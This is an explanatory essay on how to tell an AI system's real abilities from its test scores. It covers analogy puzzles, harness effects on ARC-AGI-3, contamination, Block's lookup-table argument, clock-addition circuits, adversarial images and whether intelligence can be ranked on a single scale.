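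Models can also fail for lack of computation during the test. A language model does a limited amount of calculation before it produces each token, a word or piece of a word. If it must answer at once, it may fail at a problem that takes many steps, just as a student may fail to do a sum in her head that she could do on paper. When the model writes out its reasoning first, each token allows more calculation and adds to a record of intermediate results. An experimental model by Geiping and colleagues can do more calculation without writing anything, because the tester can choose how many times it processes a sentence internally. One sentence was about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big. With more rounds, the same model switched to "glow sticks" on the same question.

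The remaining factor is interference between two processes inside the same model. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition that wraps round, as on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. The network first memorised the answers in its training data and then developed a general method, but for a while the memorised answers interfered with that method on new sums. Its score on those sums rose only after further training had removed the memorised answers. A tester who looked only at the scores before then would have wrongly concluded that the network had not yet found the method.

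### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Researchers have argued at length about the role of auxiliary factors in letter-string analogies. For example, if *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, what does *i j k l* become? Most people answer *i j k m*, because the last letter moved one place along the alphabet.

Three psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 undergraduates on most puzzles of this type. They concluded that it could reason by analogy, although nobody had trained it to. Critics suspected that GPT-3 had seen so many alphabetical sequences in training that it could solve the puzzles without reasoning. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) tested this by changing the order of the alphabet. In a shuffled alphabet that contains the stretches *b f z t n* and *p d i c s*, for example, *b f z t* becomes *b f z n*, so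 *p d i c* should become *p d i s*. Hodel and West also tested people, but only to confirm that the puzzles made sense.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this more systematically. They moved 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% and did about equally well with every alphabet. GPT-4 averaged 45% and got much worse as the alphabets became stranger. To check that the models understood the new alphabets, Lewis and Mitchell asked them which letter came next, and GPT-4 was always right. On harder puzzles people also did badly, averaging 36% or less.

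The psychologists Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the critics had tested counting. They argued that a solver has to work out the position of each letter in the new alphabet, and that language models were known to be bad at counting items in a list. They gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run small programs. Without being told to, it used programs to look up letter positions, and it then did about as well as people. Its mistakes also resembled people's, in that about 46% of them followed a valid but less abstract rule, compared with 39% of people's mistakes.

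Lewis and Mitchell answered that nobody needs to know that *b* is the sixth letter, only which letter comes next, and GPT-4 could see that. They added that the inventors of these puzzles had deliberately kept arithmetic out of them. Millière and Rathkopf take a middle position. They argue that people also have to keep track of how many steps to take along the alphabet, but this takes them little effort because they can glance back at it, whereas it was a serious obstacle for the models of the time.

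Webb and colleagues' experiment shows that GPT-4 could solve the puzzles in some conditions, so it probably didn't lack the ability completely. The experiment doesn't show that counting was the obstacle, because they changed two things at once. They told the version without programs to give only the answer, but let the version with programs write out its reasoning at length. So GPT-4 may have improved because it could count, because it had more room to compute, or both.

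Another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments fits the counting explanation badly. Solvers had to fill a gap in a three-by-three grid of digits. GPT-4 got 81% right when the gap was in the bottom right corner, where such puzzles usually have it, and 48% when the gap could be anywhere. People scored 72% and 77% on the same two versions. GPT-4 could say where the gap was, and moving the gap requires no extra counting. Lewis and Mitchell were therefore right that GPT-4's skill was brittle, even if it would have been wrong to say that it could not reason by analogy.

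Newer models have made the dispute largely moot. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, repeated the shuffled-alphabet test on five models. On the harder problems, which involve steps of two letters, people in Webb and colleagues' study had scored 51.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 97.3%, while Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 scored 29.5%, about half its score on steps of one letter. Whatever held GPT-4 back therefore still affects some language models, but not all.

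### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, several of whom had also worked on *GSM-Symbolic*, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, on puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs take 31 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767.

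The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although their length limit left room for much more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Many readers took these results as proof that the models only appeared to reason.

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Alex Lawsen wrote with Anthropic's model Claude Opus and published the same month. It pointed out that the testers had required a complete list of moves. For large towers this list is longer than the model's maximum output, so the model would fail however well it understood the puzzle. In the reply's own test, several models wrote a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs. The reply also found a mistake in the test that used another puzzle,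 in which pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three, yet the Apple team had counted the models' answers to these impossible puzzles as failures. Lawsen later said that he had meant the reply as a joke and that parts of its mathematics were wrong, but the objection about the river is correct, and failing to solve an unsolvable puzzle is not evidence about a model's ability.

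Output limits explain less than the reply suggested. If each move takes about ten tokens to write, ten discs need roughly 10,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the study, had a limit of 64,000 and failed at ten discs. It also solved the five-disc tower almost every time but failed the river puzzle with three pairs. That puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, so neither output limits nor unsolvability explains the failure. The Apple team suspected that the model had seen fewer examples of the river puzzle in training.

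A long answer can also fail because of a single slip. A solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing all 1,023 moves of the 10-disc puzzle without a mistake, and practically no chance with 15 discs. Hardly anyone could recite 1,023 moves without a slip, and nobody would say that someone who slipped at move 700 didn't understand the puzzle.

The program is also ambiguous evidence, because textbooks have printed solutions to the Tower of Hanoi for decades and a model could write one from memory. But the models still failed when the Apple team gave them the method, which suggests that their difficulty on large towers was in carrying out a long procedure without error. That weakness matters to anyone who wants a model to follow a long procedure unaided. It is different from being unable to work out the procedure, which is the weakness the paper's title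 claims.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

The largest recent effect of test conditions appeared on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that compares how many moves people and machines need in unfamiliar environments. Each environment is a small turn-based game without instructions. The player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. A player who wins by prolonged trial and error uses too many moves to score well.

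On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set of tests and 99.9% in the other. The tests differed in their harness, the software that controls a model's instructions, memory and tools during a test. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so they still fit in its context window.

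These are the scores and costs at four levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning the model does:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

More reasoning helped Astra a lot with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter, where Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). So Astra did worse in the standard harness mainly because it lost its earlier work. Extra reasoning partly made up for this, perhaps because the model could work out again what it had lost.

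Constantin's title goes too far. The adapter contains no rules or solutions for the games. It gives Astra back its own earlier reasoning, which helps only if that reasoning is good. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned the games into compact logical rules, in a shorthand of its own, and used them to plan. One could test the title's claim by putting a weak model into an equivalent adapter. If the adapter produced the score, the weak model should also come close to 99.9%.

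Which score is fair depends on the question. The adapter is the fairer test of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person, because people who play the games remember what they tried a minute ago. The standard harness is like replacing a human player again and again and giving each newcomer only the last player's notes, and few people would do their best under those conditions.

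Determining which of two models is better requires testing both with the same harness. Constantin points out that many reports, including one by her own publication, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%. That is still eight times Sol's score, but part of the published gap came from the difference in harnesses. OpenAI also revised five published metrics after the launch, which is another reason to check which version of a score a report uses.

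Buyers also want to know how well the model will work in their own software. A company whose software discards the model's reasoning between steps should expect results closer to the lower score, however able the model is in better conditions. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, treat the model and its harness together as the agent, and compare the harness's storage to a notebook that a person relies on as part of their memory. On that view, the 99.9% and 62.7% scores belong to two different systems. Neither score alone would show that AI now has general intelligence, and ARC Prize says it is not claiming this.

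### Passing without the ability

A model can also pass a test without having the ability, most simply by having seen the answers. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss a story psychologists use to test whether children understand false beliefs. Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is out. Maxi should look in the blue cupboard when he returns, but a model may answer correctly only because the story is famous. If a tester gives the cupboards transparent doors, Maxi can see the chocolate in the green one, so a model that still answers "blue" has probably recalled the original story.

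The shuffled alphabet may have a milder form of this problem. Long and colleagues used a single alphabet, from a set of puzzles that researchers have shared online for years, so some of the puzzles could have been in GPT-5.4's training data. Memory seems unlikely to explain all of its success, since its score on steps of one letter rose from 89% to 99% with more reasoning, and recalling an answer shouldn't need much reasoning. But new alphabets would be a better test, and Long and colleagues recommend trying some.

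Shortcuts are harder to spot than leaked answers. In one of the tests GPT-4 had passed, the solver reads a story and picks which of two others has the same pattern of causes. Lewis and Mitchell noticed that the correct story often matched the original sentence by sentence, so a solver could choose it without thinking about causes. When they rewrote the correct stories to remove the resemblance, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%. People's accuracy fell from 78% to 70%, so people may have used the same shortcut. The test used only 18 stories, so GPT-4's larger drop could be due to chance. GPT-4 also chose correctly every time the right story came first, but only 72% of the time when it came second, while the order made no difference to people's accuracy.

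A model sometimes answers correctly largely because the answer is predictable. Van Duijn and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple code, succeeding 51% of the time when the message was a likely English sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The code was equally simple in both cases, so a test of only likely sentences would have made GPT-4 seem much better at decoding than it was. They also report that models have correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to use it, so a good definition is weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a pupil.

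### Testing a claim of hidden competence

A critic may object that this lets AI's defenders excuse any failure by saying that the model has the ability but something got in the way. The definition of competence seems to allow this, because "suitable conditions" could mean whatever conditions produce a success. A defender who uses the definition that way is no longer making a claim about the model, because no result could prove the defender wrong.

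The excuse becomes a testable hypothesis when the defender names the obstacle and says what should happen without it. Webb and colleagues named counting as the obstacle and predicted that GPT-4 would match people once it could count reliably, a prediction that could have turned out false. A named obstacle should also explain which tasks go wrong. If counting is the problem, a model should do well on tasks that need no counting, so GPT-4's trouble with the moved gap is evidence against counting as the whole explanation.

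Help given in a test must not supply the ability being tested. Firestone describes networks that labelled a picture of a cat with elephant skin as "elephant" because they relied on texture. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which only the shape was informative, and these networks answered "cat". Firestone takes this to show that such networks could use shape all along, but the new training may have created the ability. That an English speaker can learn Mandarin doesn't mean she already understands it. The experiment shows only that networks of this kind can learn to use shape. Where the help is a tool or a hint, a tester can also give it to a system that clearly lacks the ability. If that system passes too, the help is enough to pass the test without the ability.

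If too little computation explains a model's failure, more computation should raise its score, but it doesn't always. In *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini puzzles based on a well-known non-verbal IQ test, and it solved 86.6% of them. On a version with longer inputs, a wider range of values and simulated uncertainty about what the picture contained, it solved 17.0%, close to guessing, although it produced 3.4 times as much reasoning. Too little time to think is therefore no longer a good explanation for o3-mini's failure. A defender could still blame the longer inputs or the uncertainty, but would have to test those separately.

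Researchers can also look inside the model, which Millière and Rathkopf consider the most direct method. Nanda and colleagues found the general method for clock addition in the network's internal calculations before it showed in the scores. For the story about Maxi, researchers can check whether a model's internal activity records where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is. They can then alter that record, and if the answer changes, the model was probably using the information. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that such evidence is still scarce and comes mostly from small models and narrow tasks, partly because outsiders can't see inside many other models.

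No series of tests can prove that an ability is absent under every possible condition. But each time someone removes a plausible obstacle and the failure remains, it becomes more likely that the ability is missing, as it did for the networks that could not tell same from different. A chimpanzee might still master sign language under some untried method, but anyone who believes this should say what the method is.

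## Right answers reached by a different process

Even after a tester has ruled out leaked answers and shortcuts, a model may solve new problems by a method that no person uses. Some philosophers think this doesn't matter, while others, like Maudlin, think a system can give all the right answers without being intelligent at all. The claim that AI failures show a difference rather than a deficiency depends on who is right, because its defenders have to show that whatever produces a machine's successes deserves to be called intelligence.

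### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

The case for judging by results comes from Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the *Nature* article whose answer to its own question is yes. Laid out as an argument, it runs:

1. People have general intelligence, and we infer this from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads.
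2. Evidence that is good enough for a person is good enough for a machine.
3. Current language models supply such evidence, and more of it than we ask of any one person.
4. So current language models have general intelligence.

For the third line, the article sorts the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson summarises for the University of California:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation
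- expert level: gold medals in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
- superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs

In February 2026 Chen and colleagues placed the best models in the first two tiers. They had good evidence for the first tier. In a test reported in March 2025, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the real humans to be human. Chen and colleagues don't require models to reach the third tier, because hardly any person does.

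Most critics attack the second line by naming something that people have and models lack, such as a body. Chen and colleagues reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if it contacted us only by radio. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. But Hawking learned to walk and talk long before he fell ill, so his case shows that someone can remain intelligent after losing the power to move, not that anything could become intelligent without ever having acted in the world. Will Conner, who commented on the article at Daily Nous, adds that people who think intelligence needs a body usually mean some way of acting and adapting to the result, rather than a human body. A model that runs a program, reads the error message and corrects the program arguably meets that requirement.

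Critics also point out that models don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when someone asks. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) objects that general intelligence includes working out what is worth doing in a new situation, which a system without its own goals leaves to its users. The commenter considers the Oracle a poor comparison because people believed it had its own purposes and chose to wait for questions. The objection about goals has some force, but the lack of them may not be a permanent limit of the technology. Another commenter notes that companies have a reason not to build models that choose their own goals, because they want predictable products, while researchers have already experimented with agents that do.

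The third complaint is that children learn a concept from a few examples, while models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer that someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays as well as someone who took one. Chollet would reject this, because he equates intelligence with efficient learning. Elisa Freschi, another Daily Nous commenter, thinks the gap is too large to be only a difference in speed. In her view, a baby recognises a pattern, whereas a model learns through the sheer amount of data. The chess example can't settle whether it matters that babies and models learn differently, because the two chess masters presumably learned in much the same way.

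### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes an imaginary machine to show that no behaviour, however good, guarantees intelligence. Two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour-long test, so a large enough team could in principle list all those in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

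The machine stores this list. When the examiner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. When the examiner replies, it keeps only the conversations that match everything so far and takes the next line from one of them. It would pass the test whatever the examiner typed, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because even when it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

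Maudlin uses the table against Chen and colleagues' starting definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. The table could do any such task that takes place through a keyboard. It is also a problem for their account of understanding the world, in which having a model of the world "requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". The table can answer questions about that too, because its makers wrote down the answers. By this standard it has a model of the world, although it only searches a list.

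Chen and colleagues could give up the definition and keep their argument if they treated behaviour as evidence of intelligence rather than as what intelligence consists of. Wet streets are good evidence of rain even though a fire hose could have wet them. Nobody could build Block's table, which by his own rough estimate would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. A model with a trillion 16-bit numbers stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so it can't be searching such a list.

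Maudlin considers the size of the table irrelevant because the example concerns what intelligence is. That is a fair defence of the example, but it doesn't undermine the inference from behaviour to intelligence. He adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs needn't be bigger than the visible universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is in dispute.

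Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses a more ambitious reply. To explain how a compact program could pass the test, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this very interesting but takes no position on whether compactness could make the difference between having a mind and not having one. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) builds compactness into its definition by dividing a measure of how many questions a system can answer by the amount of information it stores. A table of replies to every possible 100-word conversation would score about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

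Block had anticipated this move and replied that anyone who adds a condition about how the system stores or searches for its answers has conceded that what happens inside matters. *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) avoids this concession by arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block had considered one possible gap in that behaviour, the machine's inability to discuss the latest news, and answered that an intelligent castaway couldn't discuss it either.

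He also points out that a smaller machine might do as well as most people by combining a modest list of conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. A model's limited size therefore rules out a complete table, but not a mixture of memory and tricks.

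Researchers have to look inside language models to find out whether they are such a mixture. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that memorisation and table look-up can't explain everything the models do, and that they sometimes use representations, much as a person uses a map. On Yetman's account, a state inside a system represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it lets the system behave reliably when conditions vary, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A map of Toronto, for example, carries information about the ink the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink to someone who only uses the map to find a street. Yetman leaves open whether a model's representations amount to thoughts or understanding.

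Block accepts that minds unlike ours can be intelligent. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals. Psychologists from both planets then discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours. Denying that the Martians are intelligent for that reason, he says, would be "crude human chauvinism". He objects to the table because it only repeats what someone else has thought out. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but we can't judge his intelligence from them.

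### Knowing how the machine was made

Chen and colleagues think that demanding more of machines than of people is anthropocentric bias. Maudlin thinks the demand is fair. He argues that when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we are looking for the best explanation of that behaviour, and a good explanation takes account of everything we know, including, for a chatbot, that a large team of engineers built it. He would find the inference more plausible for a silicon-based alien, which presumably evolved somewhat as we did.

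This is a reason to treat people and machines differently, so doing so isn't a bias, but the reason is much stronger for some answers than for others. Developers train language models on human writing, so a model might produce a good essay on *Hamlet* largely by imitation, and its essay is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same essay by a pupil. Imitation explains the network method much less well, because nobody had written that method down. The point about origins isn't enough to justify Maudlin's refusal to let any output persuade him. He bases that refusal on the lookup table, but the table shows only that good output doesn't guarantee intelligence. Good output could still make intelligence very likely.

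Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, takes the point about origins further. In his view, only the human mind is a black box. We don't fully understand what produces human behaviour, so we can explain it only by intelligence. We can explain a language model's behaviour without intelligence, because we know that the model works by statistically predicting the next token. He would accept that a machine is intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

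By this test, if neuroscientists one day explained everything we do by the activity of our nerve cells, we would have no evidence that people are intelligent. But an explanation in terms of nerve cells doesn't compete with one in terms of intelligence, because the nerve cells may be how the intelligence works. Likewise, we can know that developers trained a model to predict tokens without knowing which calculations it learned to make. Bergen, one of the four who wrote the *Nature* article, says of these systems that "we do not understand why we were successful". *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) says that it is an error to treat next-token prediction as proof that a model has no access to meaning, and that the opposite error is to treat fluent answers as proof of human-like understanding.

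The philosopher Edward Feser argues in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) that computers can only imitate intelligence, and he doesn't think the matter depends on weighing evidence. He defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. In his view, computers can't do this because they respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. He compares them to stage magicians, whose tricks may become more convincing but will never be magic, because sleight of hand is the wrong kind of method to produce it.

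The comparison works for magicians because we know that sleight of hand is all they use. Nerve cells, like computers, respond to physical signals and not to meanings, so Feser needs a further argument to show that brains can do what computers can't. A reader of his blog similarly asked how people could learn meanings from only sounds, marks and other people's behaviour. AI failures also prove little on Feser's view. He says that people can often show that AI programs don't understand by tripping them up, but he also says that fixing such errors would only improve the imitation, which suggests that the errors are not what makes it an imitation.

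### Matching verdicts, different criteria

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus draw on experiments as well as concepts to argue that language models produce increasingly good statistical approximations of intelligence, and that Chen and colleagues mistake these for intelligence itself. Very different processes can lead to similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons that had learned to pick out photographs with people in them could also do so with new photographs, but this doesn't show that pigeons can reason flexibly about people.

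Their main evidence about language models comes from Loru and colleagues' *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models' ratings often matched the human ones, but the models relied on different criteria. When a source was controversial and the evidence about it was mixed, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, explaining that they were uncertain, that nobody had corroborated the source's claims, or that a mistake could have serious consequences. The models tended to give confident verdicts on the same sources, even when the material included an explicit statement that the evidence was uncertain.

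So agreement on ratings can conceal different ways of judging. Other behaviour in the experiment, namely the confidence and the stated reasons, can still reveal the difference. Using different criteria isn't a fault in itself. A chemist who detects a fake wine in the laboratory uses different criteria from a taster and may be the better judge. Confidence without good evidence is a fault in any judge, because a reader who relies on the ratings can't tell which ones to double-check.

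Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs Leiter Reports, says law professors have found that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes decide partly for political or economic reasons that they leave out of their written opinions, and models learn from the opinions. A commenter replied that this makes the models ignorant, not unintelligent. That is a good reply, because the students make the same mistake for the same reason.

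The phrase "statistical approximation" adds little to these findings. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that current systems lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and check their work. Anyone can test whether a system has these abilities, and a statistical process might turn out to have them. They also say that AI solves open mathematical problems mainly by rapidly searching and recombining existing techniques. That reasonably described early results on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which people turned out to have solved already. It is a less convincing reason to dismiss the network method, which computer scientists had sought for decades. People also solve many problems by combining techniques they already know.

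In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call it the "ascription fallacy" to infer from a machine's human-level results that it works as people do. Their warning applies to claims that models think like us, which Chen and colleagues don't make. They say that an intelligent system need not copy the human mind.

### Addition by rotation

Millière and Rathkopf call the opposite mistake "mechanistic chauvinism", the tendency to treat any substantial difference between a model's method and ours as evidence that the model's method isn't general, however well the model does. They propose asking instead whether the method works on new cases. A model that had only memorised a huge list of sums would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't do a sum missing from the list. But a model with a general method would be competent, even if no person adds that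 way.

The network that Nanda and colleagues trained on clock addition is a real example. Its clock had 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. A person adding 100 and 50 on such a clock would get 150 and subtract 113, which leaves 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network saw the answers to 30% of them in training. When Nanda and colleagues examined its calculations, they found that it had learned to add by rotating around circles:

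1. It gives each number a position on a circle, described by the sine and cosine of an angle.
2. It combines the two positions using rules from trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives the position of the sum. A full turn leads back to the start, so the network never needs to subtract 113.
3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer gets 1, the highest possible score.
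4. It does the same on several circles with different spacing, adds up the scores and chooses the answer with the highest total.

An ordinary 12-hour clock shows why it needs more than one circle. Take 9 + 5, which should give 2. On the first circle each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. But the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 are only 30° away and score almost as well. On a second circle, where each hour is 150°, those neighbours are far from the right answer:

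| Possible answer | First circle | Second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With one circle, the right answer leads by only 0.13, but with two it leads by 1. On a 113-hour clock, its lead over its neighbours on the first circle would be only about 0.002, so a tiny inaccuracy could produce a wrong answer. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles, each with its own frequency. To check that the network relied on these circles, the researchers removed parts of its calculations. Removing any of the five frequencies made its answers much worse, but removing other frequencies did not.

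After enough training, the network correctly answered almost all of the roughly 8,900 sums it had never seen. Someone who had memorised only the training answers would have to guess at these and be right about once in 113 tries. So the network can do clock addition, and it would be chauvinism to deny this just because people don't add with cosines.

The network's method is general only within a narrow range, however. A pupil who understood the 113-hour clock could move on to a 114-hour one, but the network would need new training. A table of all 12,769 answers would also do just as well on every sum, so nobody could tell the network from the table by their answers alone. To know that the network isn't a table, we have to know which sums it saw in training or look inside it, as we would expect from Block's argument.

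It is much harder to say which questions are new to a language model. Some commenters on Leiter Reports argue that models can only interpolate, meaning they fill gaps between their training examples and can't go beyond them. Another replies that nobody can define the range of examples in a training set that includes much of the internet. Text and images can also vary in so many ways that almost any new input lies outside the earlier examples in some respect.

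### Adversarial images

Image-recognition networks are a harder case for the test of generality, because they pass it on ordinary photographs but fail it on altered copies that look the same to us. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a picture of a panda. People see no change, but the network went from 58% confidence that the picture showed a panda to 99% confidence that it showed a gibbon.

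Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that such networks don't learn the concepts behind the labels, even when they do very well on normal tests. They compared the networks to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it. On this reading, someone who knows what a panda is would not stop recognizing one because of a pattern too faint to see.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered a photograph of a dog, for example, imperceptibly until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this to a collection of small photographs in ten categories, choosing each new category at random, so most of the labels looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

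If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful and scored about 10%, the rate for guessing. It scored 63%, compared with 95% for a network trained normally. In a stricter version, the researchers always gave each category the same wrong label, for example labelling every altered dog as a cat. A network that learned from what people can see would then label real dogs as cats and get nearly everything wrong. The network trained on these images still got 44% right. The alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats and help to identify them, although people don't notice them. This suggests that the original network was using real information about cats that the alteration had added to a picture of a dog, rather than making a random error.

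Later work complicates this account. In a published response in 2019, Preetum Nakkiran constructed altered images that fool a network but teach a new one nothing useful, so some adversarial images are simply errors. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), found that the hidden patterns are much less useful to networks that learn without labels, for instance by filling in missing parts of pictures, while the features people rely on remain useful to those networks. Veerabadran and colleagues reported in 2023 that the alterations also affect people, slightly but reliably influencing their choices when they had to say which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat.

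Goodfellow and colleagues' conclusion was therefore too strong, at least for the networks Ilyas and colleagues studied. A dog may recognise its owner by a smell that no person would notice. Someone wearing the owner's coat might briefly fool the dog but not the owner's friends, yet nobody would say that the dog had never learned to recognise its owner.

Even so, the network's way of recognising a panda works only on the original photograph, while people's also works on the altered one. Bartoldson and colleagues found in 2024 that their best network, trained to resist such alterations, got 74% of altered pictures right, compared with about 90% for people. People made errors because some of the alterations had changed what the picture appeared to show. The network's errors on altered pictures hardly matter for sorting holiday photographs, which nobody is likely to tamper with, but they matter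 a great deal for a car that reads road signs, because someone could alter a sign on purpose.

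## Whether intelligence can be ranked on one scale

The same image network can be good enough to sort holiday photographs but too easily fooled to read road signs, so there is no single answer to how well it sees. But people who call AI "less intelligent" or "more intelligent" than humans assume that both can be ranked on one scale. The milder deficiency claim, that AI has less intelligence rather than none, depends on the same assumption.

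Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any ranking of intelligence on one scale is arbitrary. They oppose what they call the linear model, which places all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on a line from less to more intelligent. In this model, chess computers and other narrow programs are low on the line, AGI is about level with humans, and superintelligence is far beyond them. Forecasts of an "intelligence explosion" also depend on the linear model, since graphing the explosion requires a quantity on the vertical axis.

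### The case against a line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that "human-level" is a poor reference point on a single scale of intelligence because it keeps moving. People treated mastery of chess as a summit of human intellect until computers achieved it. The term is also vague, since nobody has said how much strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. And it is hard to see why the standard should be human. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, so AI could be measured against apes instead. A human standard favors what people happen to be good at, such as learning languages, over what they find hard, such as abstract logic, reading quickly and keeping many things in mind at once.

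These complaints don't rule out a single scale of intelligence. "Tall" is also vague, and its meaning differs between a primary school and a basketball team, but heights still form a single scale. If intelligence were like height, we would only need to use the phrase "human-level" more carefully.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a better reason for thinking that intelligence is not like height. Like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence as success at many goals in many environments, but they require that the success come from using information. There are countless goals and environments, and someone has to decide how much each one counts. A language model on an unpowered server in the desert would achieve nothing, but people achieve little at the bottom of the sea and can't navigate by echo as dolphins do. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another formula that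 is about as plausible will give a very different number. Leike and Hutter's result is an extreme case, since changing the reference machine can move an agent from near the top of the scale to near the bottom.

### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose a machine scores 90 on proofs, 90 on translation and 30 on counting objects in pictures, while a person scores 70 on all three.

| Weights for proofs, translation and counting | Machine | Person | Who is ahead |
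|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 70 | 70 | Neither |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 84 | 70 | Machine |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 54 | 70 | Person |

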